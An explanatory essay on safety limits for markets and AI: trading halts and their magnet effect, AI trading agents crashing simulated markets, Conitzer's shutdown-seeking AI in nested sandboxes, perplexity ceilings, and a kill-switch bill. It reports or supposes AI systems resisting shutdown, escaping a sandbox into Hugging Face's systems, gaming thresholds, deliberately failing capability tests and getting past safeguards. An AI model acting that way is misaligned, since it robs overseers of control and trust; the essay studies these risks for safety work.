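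The halt closes the market once the price falls below

(1 − α) × starting price

where α is the permitted fall, and the market stays closed until the dividend is paid. The optimist could now be ruined by bad news with no chance to sell, and so refuses to hold any shares on credit. The pessimist has to take them, and the price must drop to whatever the pessimist will pay.

As a rough illustration, suppose the share is worth 100 to the optimist and 80 to the pessimist. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price is about 98 without a halt, but it has to be 80 at the moment of closure. If they are equally rich, the price only drops from 90 to 80. This is why, surprisingly, a halt in the model adds most to volatility when pessimists are few.

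The optimist expects the closure and starts selling before it happens, so prices are lower and less stable even while they are still well above the trigger. The halt therefore makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. This effect is negligible when the price is far from the trigger, grows as the price approaches it, and vanishes at the end, when the market would have reached it anyway. An exchange that picks a set point using price records from before it had halts will therefore underestimate how often the limit will trip. BOFIT's count of 20 suspensions came from a period without halts, so the true number might have been higher.

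The model leaves out the panic and missing information that halts are meant to deal with, so it does not show that halts are harmful overall. Chen and colleagues present it as a measure of the harm to weigh against the benefits of halts. Even in the model, a tight limit makes very large daily price swings rarer, although it makes medium-sized ones more common. Because the market in the model stays closed for the rest of the trading day, the model describes the Chinese 7% level better than it describes a 15-minute pause.

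### Evidence for and against

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds a test on real trades. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the data as transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. At each moment the researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger for a halt. As that distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The pattern fits the model but doesn't prove that the halt was the cause, because a market without halts would probably also be more volatile when down 6% than when down 1%.

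Studies of China's two bad days have reached conflicting results. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of individual shares and found that prices tended to fall further as a trigger approached. This effect was stronger for the trigger that closed the market for the day than for the one that caused a 15-minute halt, as expected if traders fear being locked in. A more recent study of the same two days, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, also concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

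By contrast, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two Chinese trigger levels. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied Chinese index futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They found that the chance of a price fall and volatility stayed steady as a halt approached, but sudden price jumps became more likely. The thirty million observations come from only four trips of the breakers on two days, and the market had other reasons to fall. *Herding and China's market-wide circuit breaker* found that traders copied one another extensively before and after the halt on 4 January.

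The best evidence against the magnet effect comes from Europe. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two large European exchanges. As the price neared the trigger, trading became slower and less aggressive, and falling prices began to reverse. This was true whether or not the exchange disclosed its limits.

Some claims about the March 2020 halts are more confident than the evidence supports. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run such halts, found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The MWCB Working Group also saw no evidence at 7% or 13% of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the index nears a halt level. It drew no conclusion about 20% for lack of data.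 It reasoned that 7% hadn't drawn the index down, because the index kept falling after each halt. That doesn't follow, because traders could have rushed towards 7% and then gone on selling. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening bell, one of them after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush during normal trading. The exception was 18 March, when the market slid towards the level for two hours.

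The studies disagree less if the pull depends on how much a halt harms the people caught in it. Short European interruptions show no pull, and the strongest sign of one comes from the Chinese threshold that shut the market until the next day. On this view, an exchange should keep its halts short and its set points far from ordinary price movements. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the model, told Vereckey that a volatile market such as China's needs a wider band than the American one, and that regulators should monitor direct signs of disorderly trading, not prices alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches the similar theoretical result that a halt triggered by volatility causes less of this trouble than one triggered by a price level.

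### Whether AI agents would rush

The same effect could appear among AI agents only if they knew, or could work out, roughly where the limit was and how close the reading was to it. A pause would also have to disrupt something they were trying to do, such as complete a purchase, and they would have to be able to avoid that disruption by acting sooner. Finally, acting sooner would have to push the reading towards the limit.

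The last condition holds almost automatically for one of the readings that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, the number of transactions per minute. Hurried selling lowers a share price only if too few buyers appear, but every hurried transaction adds to the transaction count. Suppose 1,000 agents normally make 10 transactions a minute each, and the system pauses at 15,000 a minute. A busy spell raises the total to 13,000, or 13 per agent. If 300 agents expect a pause and double their rate to finish in time, they add 3,900 transactions, and the new total of 16,900 triggers the pause.

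The proposed reset could strengthen the incentive. US traders know that a first halt will last 15 minutes, whereas an agent economy would stay paused until overseers had diagnosed the problem. A diagnosis is a better test than a timer of whether the danger has passed, but waiting for one makes the pause longer, harder to predict and therefore more worth avoiding. The exemption for essential activity gives agents, or their owners, a reason to describe their work as essential.

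Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite behaviour. They expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing bursts of transactions, so they want the exact trigger conditions kept secret. Both behaviours are plausible. One agent among thousands has reason to rush, because it gains little by holding back when the others may trip the limit anyway. A large group under common control can keep the total down, so it has reason to stay just below the limit. Secrecy should make that harder. It is less clear that secrecy would also prevent a rush, since Clapham found no rush even where the limits were public, and agents might infer a hidden limit from the times it was triggered before.

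*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a laboratory market known for producing bubbles and crashes among human traders. The models traded more consistently than humans, and large bubbles did not reliably form. Agents like these may be less prone to panic. But their strategies were also less varied, so if one judged it sensible to leave early, many others might leave at the same moment.

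Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that kind of uniformity. They recorded how three recent language models traded a single position, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. All three models sold everything after one fake headline, and with 400 such agents the market crashed in every run. In another test, with no attacker, a crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when 400 agents sold as prices fell.

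The simulation included the pause that US exchanges apply to single shares, but the pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says this pause begins only if the price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. The agents' orders all arrived within one decision cycle, so the delay may have made the pause too slow. Two other controls removed both effects: fixed loss limits outside the model, and an automatic freeze that stopped orders without waiting for a language model to respond. None of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a freeze.

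These results concern whether a halt can stop agents that are already selling. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents sell sooner because they expect a halt, although the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could run two versions of a simulated market with the same news, tell the agents in only one version that trading halts after a 7% fall, and compare how often prices fall that far. The question is already practical because Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US brokerage, had more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, and the halt levels in those markets are public.

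## Limits triggered by how capable an AI system is

Spending caps, classifiers and trading halts respond to something an AI system does. Other proposed limits would stop the system, or stop its developer from building it, once its abilities passed a chosen level. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explains that such a limit might fail just when people need it, because a system capable enough to trip the limit may also be capable enough to prevent the shutdown. A boiler would have the same problem if rising pressure also tightened the valve's spring.

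A system doesn't have to value its own survival to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off on the way. Almost any goal gives a machine the same reason to keep running. Conitzer also cites an experiment by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents to seek out unfamiliar situations but didn't reward them for surviving. The agents still avoided dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which had become too familiar. This behavior is a long way from disabling an off-switch.

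One existing remedy is to build AI that accepts shutdown whenever people ask for it. This works only if people can tell when to ask, and do ask even while the system is making them money. Another remedy is a tripwire, which monitors the system for dangerous thoughts or actions. But people may not know what to look for, and a capable system may hide the evidence.

### Shutdown as the goal

Conitzer proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of switching itself off and the secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't. A system of ordinary ability cannot reach the off-switch, so it does the useful work, but one far more capable than its developer expected can reach the switch and turns itself off. In another version, shutdown is the only goal, and the developer promises to switch the system off once it has done its work reasonably well.

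The developer puts the system inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and a simple, fast and reliable off-switch sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developer can make it. The system exchanges text with people through a narrow interface, which is a weak point in both barriers because the system might persuade somebody to help it.

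A system with any of the worrying abilities must therefore be able to use it to open the inner sandbox. If the worry is unrestricted access to the web, the developer can set up a public website and tell the system that visiting it once will trigger the shutdown. If the worry is manipulation, the developer can provide puzzles about what other people believe and intend, and make a correct solution open the sandbox. The difficulty of the puzzles is the set point, so they have to be easier than actually manipulating someone.

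A system's incentive to keep a reading low undermines many other limits. This design reverses that incentive, because a system that seeks shutdown has a reason to push the reading up, but it cannot solve a puzzle beyond its ability.

The two goals can fit together. Suppose the system loses 2 points for every hour it runs and earns 1 point for every hour of useful work. An hour of work then scores −1, an hour spent trying to reach the switch scores −2, and an hour switched off scores 0. If the system can reach the switch, its best choice is to press it at once. Otherwise, its best choice is usually to work. Now add 3 points to every hour of running. Work still scores higher than searching, but its score is now +2, so the system has a reason to avoid the switch. A developer who mistakenly makes the score for work positive therefore creates the problem the design was meant to solve.

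Conitzer credits the basic idea to Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and suicide in universal artificial intelligence* (2016) and especially to Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025). This earlier work discusses AI that seeks its own shutdown, dangerous abilities that give access to the shutdown button, and access to the button as a reward for completed tasks.

### What the theorem assumes

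Conitzer describes a system by its capabilities vector, a list of scores with one for each ability. Let c be any vector that would make a system dangerous. The theorem assumes that there is always a lower vector, a, for which four things are true:

1. Any system at a or above can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will at some point try a system, b, that lies between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
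3. System b will immediately break out and press the button.
4. Developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If all four hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous system. Suppose somebody did create a dangerous system, c. They would have tried b earlier, b would have broken out and switched itself off, and they would have stopped there, so they would never have created c.

The proof is short because the assumptions already establish nearly everything it needs. Conitzer calls them strong and presents them as a way to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

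The first assumption requires the developer to foresee every dangerous ability. If the only exits are a website and some puzzles about people, a system that can design a pathogen but is poor at both may never get out. Conitzer replies that, with luck, some other ability may emerge earlier and open the sandbox. That is more likely if abilities improve together than if one improves much faster than the rest.

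The second assumption rules out large jumps. Say the sandbox opens at a score of 5 for both hacking and persuasion, and danger begins at 7. A developer whose models go from 4 to 6 gets a warning, but one whose models go from 4 to 8 does not. Progress is not always gradual. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on one measure of basic training, then a huge jump to GPT-6.2.

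The third assumption is the most doubtful, given how current models behave. In tests by Ramp and Gomez, some models ignored a permitted way to stop, and Conitzer points out that a prompt is only one influence on a language model. If earlier training taught the model to complete every objective it receives, it may put off the shutdown to finish the secondary task. Researchers could easily test this by giving current models a simple way to exit and counting how often they press the button, but Conitzer reports no experiment. Even a good result would be incomplete evidence, because a model can appear to pursue the right goal in tests and behave differently elsewhere.

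AI systems can break out of a barrier without having a goal of switching themselves off, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agents entered Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. Their task gave them no reason to shut down, and breaking out did not trigger a shutdown.

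The fourth assumption is about how developers behave. A company whose system keeps switching itself off has an expensive product it can't use, and the quickest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. That is like screwing down the spring of a relief valve because it keeps opening. Conitzer thinks a restart could make sense if the developer first studied the shutdown and learned something that made it comfortable proceeding. According to the paper, though, repeated restarts would probably end with a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated. The assumption also has to cover every developer who could build c, including rivals who never saw the shutdown.

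Conitzer also considers a more modest claim, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures does no harm. This cannot be proved in general, because an AI that would have shut itself down might have been good for the world. The claim requires assuming that people would rather lose that possible benefit than take the risk. A more worrying exception follows from Conitzer's remark that a shutdown-seeking system may gather power while it cannot yet reach the switch. If the inner sandbox is too strong, the shutdown goal could give the system a motive for harm that its useful work alone would not.

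### Objections and replies

A system could pursue shutdown in terrible ways. It might blow up the world, frighten its operators into shutting it down, or first build other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer's main reply is to make the button by far the easiest route and to state in the goal that any other route is worse. The goal should be to press the button and thereby shut down, because a system told only to press the button may find a way to do so without shutting down, and one told only to shut down may ignore the button. Research on making AI change its surroundings as little as possible would help, but it is unfinished.

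A stranger objection comes from some versions of decision theory. If many similar systems are all trying to shut down, each should help the others first, because its own decision to help is evidence that similar systems will decide the same way and help it. A developer could respond by specifying that a system should shut down without help from other AIs. Conitzer admits that this reasoning may seem fanciful for current models, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how a system as capable as a human would reason.

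Another danger is that an AI might work for years, until hospitals and power companies relied on it, and then solve the last puzzle and switch itself off. To avoid this, Conitzer suggests using puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves. Going back to an earlier model might limit the damage from a shutdown, but not if the solution came from a widely publicised discovery that the earlier model could also use.

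The system might also waste time looking for a way to shut down. Conitzer expects developers can arrange the incentives so that it soon gives up and works. In the calculation above, an hour of searching loses 1 point of work, and success saves 1 point for each hour that remains. With 100 hours left, searching is worthwhile only if the chance of success in that hour is above about 1%. With 10,000 hours left, a chance of 0.01% is enough. The design therefore suits short assignments better than indefinite operation. The weight on shutdown must also be finite, because if shutdown took absolute priority over work, any chance of success would justify another hour of searching.

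### A ceiling measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a limit that would act earlier, on developers instead of on finished systems. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI far smarter than people, becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

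Downes considers this a fancy way of avoiding limits altogether. That criticism is fair if companies can decide, when they reach a threshold, that their existing safeguards are good enough, but it is too harsh if they have to specify the required safeguards in advance.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

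perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is √0.0625 = 0.25, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so this limit would trip when perplexity fell to a set level.

Developers usually report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published some of the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that they could serve as a basis for shared safety standards. The table converts the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) to perplexities,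 assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Average (geometric) probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | the first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | further transformative abilities, still expected |

A gain of 10 percentage points in average probability separates GPT-3.5 from a model that produces new mathematics, so the measurement has to be precise, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data is limited. Choosing the set point is even harder. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. An engineer who sets a relief valve knows roughly where the vessel will fail, but AI developers learn which abilities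 come with a given loss only after a model has reached it.

Perplexity also depends on how a program divides text into tokens. Suppose one program splits a word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is 2. If another program treats the same word as a single token and its model gives it a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

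### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures. He wants them to help prevent AI systems from building ever better AI systems without human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

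Loss does not measure what a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan uses. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
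| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A safety limit needs an upper bound, because without one a developer that stays within the limit may still have a dangerous model.

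Kaplan's second objection is that a company can easily worsen its model's loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

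A subtler version need not look absurd. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer makes it give a probability of one in a billion, instead of 0.4, to a rare group of tokens that make up 1% of the test text. The loss rises by

0.01 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.000000001) ≈ 0.20

The model's reading is now 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's, while the other 99% of its predictions are as good as before. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability. They warn that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company adopts a different training objective for ordinary reasons.

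The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting loss could therefore make it a worse proxy, much as training against a reward model makes its score less reliable.

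Pachocki had already conceded part of this in an essay that lists four difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting perplexity to practical tests of danger, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low the loss can go. The essay also proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures rule out only a limit based on loss alone. The remaining disagreement is about which other measurements should be binding.

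Kaplan wants three measurements: a capability score for the fully trained model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the results. These measure the danger more directly than loss does, but a model that recognised a capability test could deliberately do badly on it. Loss is calculated directly from the probabilities that a newly pretrained model computes, so it is probably harder for the model to manipulate, even if the company could do so easily.

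A fixed limit on training computation, another possible measure, allows increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, far below outside estimates. A limit on loss would at least reflect improvements in pretraining.

### Progress that waits behind the limit

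A ceiling on capability has no outlet for the research progress that builds up behind it, as a relief valve has for pressure. Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods, which their companies would hold in reserve. If the limit was then loosened, or one company broke it, capabilities could quickly return close to their original path. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. A company that expected a ceiling might hurry to finish a model first, much as traders may sell before a trading halt.

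Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They think stored-up progress makes a pause harmful only if the faster growth afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. They expect people to notice blatant cheating, and think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would solve much of the comparison problem. But Pachocki's essay does not specify who would adjudicate. Larsen and colleagues would also prefer a version that slowed research into pretraining methods as well. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the ceiling.

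Another way to slow the process is to restrict how companies use a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies should not use internal models that advance the frontier to do AI research for a set number of days after training. The limit would reset on a timer, as a US trading halt does. According to Faisal, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement. Such a delay gives people time to evaluate the last model, but whether it makes the next one safer depends on how they use that time.

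### A switch that works on a government order

Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, a few days after news of the Hugging Face incident. According to a press release from the bill's sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

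According to Roll Call, a company without such a switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day. Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

This switch is closer to a hand-operated shut-off valve than to a relief valve, because no measurement triggers it. Officials would not have to agree on a measure of capability, and they could consider evidence that no score captures, such as an attack already under way. But an agent can do a great deal of damage in the time three departments take to confer. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.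 Lieu's bill names the official who gives the order, but the coverage rules that would settle much of the rest don't exist yet.

The bill would still be useful to the other two proposals, because a ceiling or a promise to stop is of little use if a company can't reliably halt its system. But the bill still faces the problem that Conitzer starts from. A company can show that its switch stops a model that doesn't resist, but that is poor evidence that the switch would stop a model able and inclined to resist. Shutting down the model also might not stop programs it had already started on other companies' computers.

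An order can also cut off far more than the government intended. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.
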